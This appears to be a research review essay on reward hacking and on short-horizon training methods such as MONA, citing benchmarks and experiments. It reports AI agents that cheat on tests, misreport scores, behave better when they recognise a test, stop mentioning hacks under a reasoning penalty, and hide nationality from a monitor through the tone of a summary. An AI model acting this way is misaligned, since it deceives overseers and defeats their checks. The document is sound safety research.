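The agents in this model know the odds of an audit, but a learner has to discover them from experience. Suppose an audit takes place in one episode in 1,000, always catches tampering, and carries a penalty of 1,000 for it. The expected penalty of 1 is larger than the gain of 0.8. But an agent that tampers in 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of never being audited, in which case training would reinforce the tampering every time.

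Evidence is mixed on whether agents treat rules as obstacles. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents office-style work with a rule in the documentation. In 98.3% of 1,016 violations, the rule had appeared in front of the agent before it started using its work tools. In a sample judges examined, the agents usually wrote the rule down before breaking it, and their most common justification was the user's goal (83% of cases). *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that some agents described safety constraints as "defects" standing in the way of a performance target. One model honestly reported a poor patient-satisfaction score when explicitly told to reach the target, but invented better scores when it only had an incentive to reach it.

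In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), by contrast, one sentence stopped the cheating. The agents faced a programming task whose tests contradicted its specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. When the researchers stated whether the tests or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and the agent reported the conflict in all but one. These agents had apparently misjudged what the user wanted, or had used the ambiguity as an excuse. An agent that saw instructions only as obstacles would have had little reason to change its behaviour.

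Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest version of the instructions, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut cheating by about three quarters, but eight models still cheated and four cheated more than they had without the warning.

Motivated reasoning is easier to document. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a second model to rate how genuine a model's reasoning was, and found that motivated reasoning increased on every task as reinforcement learning progressed. The models used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles. In one example from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent admits to itself that a statement is false and then decides that "it's not a lie". However, a model can learn motivated reasoning without being rewarded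 for it. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) found that models picked it up by imitating another model's outputs, even when no answer in the training data would have broken a rule. Motivated reasoning in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about that model's own reward.

At least one recent model behaves differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns a test rather than alignment training, but it shows the ability that Baum's argument requires. According to *why do models task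 game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all influence whether the model games a task. These beliefs correspond roughly to q and g.

Reinforcement learning does not always make models try to please the grader. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research used invented documents to teach models that a grader and some other authority wanted different things, and found that the models shifted towards pleasing the grader as training progressed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this shift. Baum's argument is compatible with this result, because training can reinforce violations in an agent that has no concept of a grader.

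Much of the evidence that more training makes violations harder to detect is anecdotal. OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could replace some of the anecdotal evidence.

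### A penalty on written reasoning

Google created one such pressure by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

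Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the same period. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth.

The penalty on the reasoning left the gain from a shortcut unchanged. A model could avoid that penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and only giving up the shortcut reduced its reward. A monitor that relied entirely on the written reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end, so the penalty needed to deter them would have risen by about 40%.

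In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than longer training alone, caused the decline. The accidental run was small and not part of any production model. The result shows that training can make detection less likely, though a penalty on actions might have had a smaller effect. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

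### Falling rates of cheating

Despite these problems, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their competitors' models. The figures reported in the news in December 2026 come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

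The table combines figures from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven of the 20 places.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
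| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

As recently as July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan used different tasks, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But the large gaps within Gray Swan's own ranking show that highly capable models need not cheat often on ordinary tasks, and suggest that developers' training choices greatly affect how often models cheat. Patching may be one of those choices, although we can't tell from the rankings which ones lowered the rates.

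A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that a model recognises tests. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed what its solutions did, although peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem and that the few cases flagged by the graders were errors. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a task that was not built as a trap. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 improved mainly on recognisable traps and otherwise exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

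The measured rate of cheating also depends on how often judges detect it. If agents cheat in 10% of runs and judges detect one case in ten, the published rate is 1%. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human and model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes but does not cover loopholes that nobody knows about.

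When agents work together, a missed case can lead other agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents copied cheats that the system had accepted, often giving the acceptance as their reason.

There is still a good case for patching present systems. Farquhar and colleagues, who propose short-horizon training as an alternative, advise against using it on today's models because those models can do only limited harm. Monitoring and patching can catch many faults without the loss of ability that a short horizon may bring. They gave this advice in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, and it depends on missed violations doing little damage. They expect future agents to find strategies that no overseer can recognise as bad. For such a strategy q is 0, so any positive gain satisfies g > qp, however large the penalty.

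## How a short horizon removes an incentive

A short optimisation horizon directly lowers the gain from misbehaviour, whereas a penalty can lower it only when an overseer detects the misbehaviour. With γ = 0.9, tampering with the sensor returns 0.8 more than honest work. With γ = 0, it returns 1 less, so training discourages tampering even if nobody notices it.

### One step and two steps

With a one-step horizon, training credits the reward of 2 only to the false claim that earned it. That reward therefore never reinforces tampering, even if the agent can predict receiving it.

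A two-step horizon restores the incentive. The credit for tampering becomes 0 + 2 = 2, or 1.8 if training also discounts at γ = 0.9, while honest work still gets 1. If the agent first had to open the sensor's casing, the false claim would come on the third step, so a two-step horizon would credit opening the casing with 0. A horizon of h steps therefore excludes a reward from an action's credit only if the reward arrives at least h steps after the action. To choose h, designers need some idea of how soon the quickest hack could produce a reward.

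The short horizon removes the incentive to set up the hack, but the agent still has an incentive to use a hack that is already in place. If an agent with a one-step horizon finds the sensor already altered, it gets a reward of 2 immediately for a false claim, so training reinforces making false claims in that situation.

### Discounting, cut-offs and episodes

Designers can shorten a horizon in several ways, which are easy to compare using the notation in *Defining Myopia* (Demski, 2019). In this notation, f_n(i) is the weight of the reward at step i in the decision at step n.

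| Limit | Weight on the reward at step i, from step n onwards | Later payoffs that can still outweigh an immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | γ^(i−n) | Any that are large enough |
| Cut-off after M further steps | γ^(i−n) up to step n + M, then 0 | Those within the next M steps |
| Episodes | 1 until the episode ends, then 0 | Those within the same episode |
| Immediate reward only | 1 at step n, then 0 | None |

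Discounting only weakens an incentive. A payoff of R that arrives after k steps is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 whenever γ^k·R is greater than 1. With γ = 0.5, R has to exceed 8 for a delay of three steps and 1,024 for a delay of ten. Whether discounting suppresses the incentive depends on how much reward the environment can offer, which designers may not know.

Tampering is harder to deter when its payoff repeats. Suppose the altered sensor lets the agent make a false claim worth 2 on every later step. The discounted return from tampering is then 2γ/(1 − γ), which is above 1 when γ is above 1/3. A discount factor of 0.4, which is low enough to deter tampering for a single false claim, is therefore too high when the agent can repeat the claim.

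A hard cut-off gives no direct weight to anything beyond it, however large. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia and write the objective as

π(s_i) = argmax_π ( E[ Σ_{j=i}^{i+M} γ^{j−i}·r^I(s_j, π(s_j)) ] + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, π(s_{i+M+1})) )

Here π is the policy, r^I is the ordinary reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of later usefulness. The sum includes the current reward and the next M rewards. In the tampering example, without the approval term, the agent does better by working honestly when M = 0 and by tampering when M = 1. Inside the window, γ can be as high as 1, so the agent can plan carefully over a few steps while ignoring all later rewards. Discounting alone cannot achieve both, because a γ low enough to suppress distant rewards also shrinks near ones.

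Designers using value iteration can impose the cut-off by stopping after a set number of rounds, since each round passes value back by one step. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the grid world with the camera, the agent with the shortest horizon did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did.

They concede that rewards beyond the cut-off can still matter indirectly when the window covers more than one step. Suppose that an agent with a two-step horizon and no discounting can take 0.8 and stop, or take 0 and continue. If it continues, it has two options at the second step:

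- **Option x** pays 0.6 at once and 2 on the third step.
- **Option y** pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards.

At the second step, the horizon includes the third, so the agent learns to choose x. At the first step, the horizon ends with the second, so continuing is worth only the 0.6 that x gives immediately, and the agent stops and takes 0.8. Without the reward of 2, the agent would choose y at the second step, which would make continuing worth 1, so it would continue. A reward outside the first decision's horizon has changed that decision by changing what the agent does later. With other numbers, such a reward could make the agent continue instead. Farquhar and colleagues call the effect hard to predict, but expect it to be less harmful than optimising for the later reward directly.

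Episodes also limit the horizon, because the return only counts rewards up to the end of the episode. The horizon shrinks from the full episode at the first action to one step at the last. This bounds the incentive only if nothing carries over to the next episode. If something does, as with a recommender's users, an outer loop can still give credit for it.

An agent's effects on things outside its task can also change its reward within the same episode. For example, a coding agent that can message its graders could influence them early in an episode and be rewarded for it at the end.

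### What it takes to seal an episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose reward the outside world cannot affect in this way. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

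BoMAI can plan over the whole episode, but it maximizes only that episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and all the episode's rewards are final by the time the operator leaves the room. Gaining power in the outside world therefore cannot increase its reward, and any influence it does seek stays inside the room.

The room has to be extremely well sealed. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum on either side of the inner concrete box and a Faraday cage to block electromagnetic signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams, since the computer has to stay out of reach. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think that a nation or a large company could afford to build this.

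Sealing the room is not enough, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the world, which could be wrong. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It would then have reason to trick the operator into getting someone to alter that memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself show that an agent will behave well.

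Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that also tracks what happens outside. If this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, strengthening the preference for low-memory models can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as desired. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, so its lack of ambition is not due to incompetence.

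BoMAI has no formal guarantee about its behavior before it reaches that stage, and building it would take far too much computation. The evidence for the assumption about memory is limited to ten simulated control tasks, in which the agents for larger tasks tended to have larger networks. Cohen and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

### What a short-horizon agent can gain by controlling

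Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove which control incentives are possible under MONA, their short-horizon training method. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. In their diagram, a_i is the action at step i, s_i is the state it leads to, r_i^I is the immediate reward, r_i^A is the approval, and T is the last step. Their Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

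- When a MONA agent chooses a_i, it has a control incentive over s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not over any later state or reward.
- An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to step T.

The proof looks for the chains of arrows to a utility node that a control incentive requires. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every reward is a utility node. For any later step j, the diagram contains the chain

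a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

which passes through each state on the way to the reward. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for a_i are r_i^I and r_i^A. The chains a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A still exist, so an incentive over those variables is possible. The later states also depend on the action, but no arrow leads from them back to either utility node, so the agent has nothing to gain by controlling them.

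The environment is the same in both cases, and only the reward counted in training differs. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had already suggested comparing training methods this way, since different methods can lead to different diagrams for the same task.

The theorem is most useful for ruling out incentives, because a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain. "Has" in the theorem therefore means "can have".

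The theorem also depends on the diagram being accurate. If the overseer waited to see the results before judging an action, the diagram would need an arrow from a later state to r_i^A, and the incentive could return. Even with an accurate diagram, the agent may gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Cutting only the dangerous paths

A horizon limit removes the reward for good long-term plans as well as bad ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. Designers mark part of the environment as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Training then ignores any reward that an action earns by changing the delicate part, but counts reward from the action's other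 effects, however late they come.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives 0, and take the short route on the next step. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10.

A path-specific objective scores each action by the return it would bring if the delicate part, here the person's position, changed as it would have under some default action. The simplest version holds the position at its current value. The agent is then scored as if the person were still on the path even after it barges them off, so barging scores 0 and taking the long way scores 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the person's current position is now off the path.

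The same method works for the sensor. If the designers mark it as delicate, training scores a false claim as if the sensor were still intact, so tampering earns a return of 0 whatever the discount factor.

An agent with a one-step horizon would also take the long way to the ice cream, but it would miss good plans. Suppose it could spend one step fetching a bicycle, for a reward of 0, and then ride the long way for a reward of 5. It would still walk and earn 1, while an agent with the path-specific objective would fetch the bicycle and leave the person alone.

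This method requires designers to know much more than a horizon limit does. They have to decide which parts are delicate, which is partly an ethical question, and draw an accurate causal diagram. They also have to estimate what would have happened to the delicate parts otherwise. For effects that take more than one step, they can't estimate this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. If they forget to mark something as delicate, the agent may still have an incentive to control it. A horizon limit doesn't require a list of delicate parts, and it also covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

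Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method. One of these proposals rewards a recommender according to a fixed model of its users' original preferences. They treat context swapping as a restricted version that weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced.

### Short-sighted training, goals and reasoning

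Theorem 3.1 is about training. Training an agent on immediate reward does not guarantee that it will have a short-sighted goal, meaning that its decisions give no weight to later results, or that it will reason in a short-sighted way about how to reach its goal. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the reward an agent receives in training from the utility it tries to maximise. In this sense, an agent is short-sighted if its utility is short-sighted, regardless of how it was trained. Such an agent could still have an undesirable goal, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some short-sighted goal.

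Short-sighted goals are hard to define. In Demski's first attempt, an agent is myopic if the weights f_n(i) change with the time of the decision in a way that makes its earlier and later choices conflict. The agent with the two-step horizon is myopic by this definition. At the first step it would prefer its later self to choose y, which gives a reward of 1 on the second step, but at the second step it chooses x.

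Exponential discounting is not myopic under this definition, even with γ = 0.01. As time passes, all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, so the agent's ranking of later plans does not change. The definition therefore captures inconsistency over time better than it captures a lack of interest in the future.

Under Demski's second, broader definition, an agent is myopic if it refuses some changes that would benefit at least one of its decisions and harm none. For example, a myopic agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against its past self keeps defecting, even though it would earn more by always cooperating. Demski finds this definition unsatisfying because it describes only what the agent fails to do, not what it is trying to achieve.

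Neither a one-step horizon nor a one-step goal rules out self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a system predicts whether a bank will fail, and people act on its prediction. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts survival, the bank probably survives, but that outcome is less certain. The system can therefore score better by predicting failure, and the whole benefit is in its score for that one prediction.

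In a comment on Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for a stricter requirement, that the agent's goal should concern only its output and not the output's consequences. Demski objected that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and specified that the score must not depend on those consequences at all. They did not settle on a definition, and Demski later said that all the definitions so far, including those in the post, were too hasty.

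The agent's reasoning must also be short-sighted, because an agent with a short-sighted goal can still act as if it cared about later episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that values only the current episode should press it. But suppose the agent assumes that its earlier self reasoned exactly as it does. If it decides to press, it infers that its earlier self pressed too, so it expects a reward of 1 − 10 = −9 in this episode. If it decides not to press, it expects 0. So it doesn't press the button, even though it places no value on the next episode.

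Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect on an agent. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from the agent in every episode after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point, it expects to lose by pressing. *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that short-sighted agents may also need a decision theory that excludes such reasoning, which nobody has fully worked out.

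### What no horizon limit removes

A short horizon doesn't prevent hacks that are rewarded immediately. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that an agent with a short horizon can still come across such hacks if it receives the environment's reward. BoMAI has a similar flaw within each episode. If an operator asks it to solve a problem, a convincing but wrong answer gets as much reward as a correct one unless the operator can tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues think this flaw is safe to correct by trial and error, since the agent has no incentive to affect anything outside the room.

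The size of a step matters because even a one-step horizon covers everything that happens within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. That size may be smaller for more capable agents.

An agent can also complete a hack longer than its horizon if each step happens to be rewarded on its own. Suppose that opening the sensor brought an immediate reward of 1.5, perhaps for maintenance, and also altered the sensor's readings. An agent with a one-step horizon would open the sensor for the 1.5 and then make the false claim for the 2. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for long hacks, and they think it unlikely in the real world. But because it is possible, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. They also give an example in which looking further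 ahead reduces the total reward, from 91 for an agent that looks one step ahead to −91 for one that looks two steps ahead.

An agent with no incentive to change something can still change it as a side effect of other behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on Krueger's simulated news site. They marked users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the site. They scored the recommenders as if interests had not responded to the recommendations, and the outer loop used those scores to select recommenders. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with little effect on accuracy.

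Users' interests still drifted, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster even if nothing rewards the change.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the environment is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political views may be fairly stable, since they already withstand many competing influences. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single harmful side effect can show. If the articles that interest a reader most also radicalise them, a recommender with a one-step horizon will still show those articles to get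 the next click.

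## Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

A one-step horizon removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor, but it also removes the incentive for useful preparation, such as repairing a broken sensor now to earn a reward of 5 on the next step. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) keeps the short horizon and adds the missing foresight through the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful each action will be later.

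Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a change in where an agent's foresight comes from. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover any plan that earns reward, including plans nobody understands. Under MONA, foresight comes only from the overseer's predictions, so training reinforces a preparatory step only if the overseer can see how it would help later.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea comes from *Approval directed agents* (2014) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur does not aim at any outcome, so when it plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win.

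Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh seldom has to give any and can oversee many agents at once. The Hugh that Arthur imagines can also spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment. And Hugh can rate small internal decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine. Billions of small, carefully judged decisions could make the whole system much more capable than Hugh.

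Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its designers. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur just does careless work. Hugh will soon notice, unless he approved of actions that concealed the problem.

How Hugh assigns ratings affects which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur can cross a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could avoid this by marking down risky behaviour even when he knows the bridge is sound, or by scaling the ratings to the stakes. If a fatal crossing gets −100 and a needless detour gets 0.9, the expected rating for crossing drops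 to about 0, so Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano left three questions open: whether, without an extremely able overseer, such an agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one, whether it could learn what Hugh approves of from examples, and whether it could avoid becoming goal-directed internally. The MONA experiments mostly provide evidence about usefulness. MONA is also stricter than Christiano's proposal in that its overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action, while Christiano let the imagined Hugh use hindsight.

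### The objective and the training loop

In each state s, MONA trains the policy π to choose the action a with the largest sum of immediate reward and approval:

π(s) = argmax_a [ r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a) ]

The formula has no term for rewards on later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues implement this with an ordinary policy-gradient method:

1. The current policy runs through whole episodes, as in ordinary training.
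2. The environment gives each step its immediate reward.
3. The overseer scores each step for its expected usefulness, without looking at what came of it.
4. The training program cuts each episode into separate one-step episodes and adds the approval to the reward.
5. The usual update makes an action more probable if its own reward and approval came to more than average.

The cutting in step 4 distinguishes MONA from process supervision, in which a person or a model scores each step of an agent's work. Developers who use process supervision often add up the scores over the whole episode, so an early step gets credit for later ones. This favours a process that looks good at every step and also leads to a high final score, and such a process may include a hidden hack. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same step-by-step scores, so any difference in behaviour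 came from whether training passed rewards back to earlier steps.

### When the greedy choice is the best one

The table shows MONA's total for three first actions in the sensor example. The overseer discounts later rewards at γ = 0.9.

| First action | Immediate reward | Total if approval reflects real usefulness | Total if approval reflects the sensor's later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
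| Repairing a broken sensor | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

An overseer who understands the task gives an approval of 4.5 for a repair and nothing for tampering. An agent with a one-step horizon then repairs the sensor when it is broken and does honest work when it is intact. A flat penalty for touching the sensor would punish repairs and tampering alike.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that good enough approval makes short-sighted training as effective as ordinary training. Suppose the approval for an action equals v*(s′), the best return available from the next state s′, discounted by one step. The total r^I + v*(s′) is then the action's full return, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest total in every state follows an optimal policy.

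However, "optimal" refers to the reward that the designers actually use. In the sensor example, v* includes the reward of 2 for a false claim, so ideal approval in the theorem's sense gives tampering 1.8, as in the last column. The agent then tampers whenever the sensor is intact, as it would under ordinary training. MONA is safer only if the overseer's predictions exclude rewards given in error, such as the 2 for a false claim.

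A second theorem covers approval from an imperfect expert. If approval equals the return the expert would get from the next state, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's. Suppose a chess player can say how often they would win from any position. An agent that always moves to the position with the highest win rate will win at least as often as the player, while an agent that copied the player's moves perfectly would win only as often as the player.

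The horizon also has to suit what the score measures. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, the reward learned from people's choices measured the value of each state. With the earlier numbers (ε = 0.01 and M = 20), the values are 0 for the common state, about 18.6 for the instrumental goal and 19.8 for the terminal goal. An agent that maximises the long-run total of this reward stays at the instrumental goal, collecting 18.6 at every step, and so fails to follow the best policy. An agent that looks only at the next state does follow it, because it moves on to the terminal goal for the higher score of 19.8.

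### What the overseer has to notice

To penalise tampering, an overseer has to recognise it as harmful. Under MONA, it is enough that the overseer sees no benefit in it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can extort money by emailing malicious code, but a basic scanner catches the outgoing code. If the developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because it doesn't appear to help with anything the overseer wants.

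This works only if the overseer withholds approval from steps they do not understand. If the overseer approves steps because they look impressive, training will teach the agent to produce more of them.

### Coding with self-written tests

The agent in the coding experiment was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It received a simple Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program with those tests visible. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500. Each problem also came with 10 to 20 reliable tests. To remove ambiguous problems, the researchers generated 20 solutions to each problem and kept it only if one pattern of test results was clearly the most common.

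A frozen copy of the model judged the agent's tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The judge did not score how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

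Ordinary training rewarded the agent for making the tests easy, because it credited the test-writing step with the later step's score as well as its own. MONA credited that step only with its own score, so it did not reward easy tests.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Agents under ordinary training reached higher measured returns than MONA agents but did badly on the reliable tests. MONA agents wrote better programs.

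The difference showed in the agents' tests before it was clear in the training curves. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote reasonable programs. One task was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested its function only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent included whole sentences and single letters.

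By about step 500, the ordinary agent was blatantly hacking its reward. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten tests. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which added 0.016 to the reward. On the same problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that returned a constant.

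Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so the MONA agents' good behavior was not just a result of never finding it. But MONA did not reward thorough tests, since the judge ignored coverage. The tests probably stayed varied because the model already wrote varied tests and nothing in training discouraged them. If the model had started out writing tests with little variety, this approval signal might not have corrected this.

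The starting point was also artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think this instruction subtly affected exploration.

MONA also did not eliminate the single-step hack. The agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. This was not the best strategy under the final reward, but only because such programs are long and the researchers penalised length.

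### Loan decisions

The second experiment tested whether an agent would smuggle forbidden information past a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an application for a $5,000 loan, summarised the relevant factors, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A frozen copy of the model penalised the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1, for mentioning or hinting at nationality. The decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the correct label and −1 otherwise.

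Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that covertly passing on an applicant's nationality would increase the reward. They marked applicants for acceptance if their income exceeded their expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then made every applicant with an accept label Welsh and every other applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

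Over five seeds, agents under ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and close to a perfect score, while MONA agents scored close to 0.4. Neither kind of agent triggered the monitor, and average penalties were below 0.002 for both.

To confirm that nationality was the cause, the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and kept everything else the same, including the correct labels. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would now get every decision wrong, and one that relied on cash flow would do as well as before. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

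The ordinary agents had hidden the nationality in the tone of their summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but wrote that the same figures left her very little to spare when the researchers changed her nationality to English. It cast doubt on other applicants who looked fairly sound by dwelling on information that no application contained, such as a credit history.

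An accidental result suggests that the monitor's penalty was not what taught the agents to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone of its summary. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it explored hidden ways of using nationality and seldom tried mentioning it openly. Removing a penalty on visible reasoning may therefore not be enough to keep a model's reasoning honest.

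To check whether the hack took two coordinated steps, the researchers gave the trained agents' summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it make the decision. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mainly exploiting how any reader would react to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent did much better than the copy, which means it had learned both to write the signal and to read it.

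### Blocking the camera

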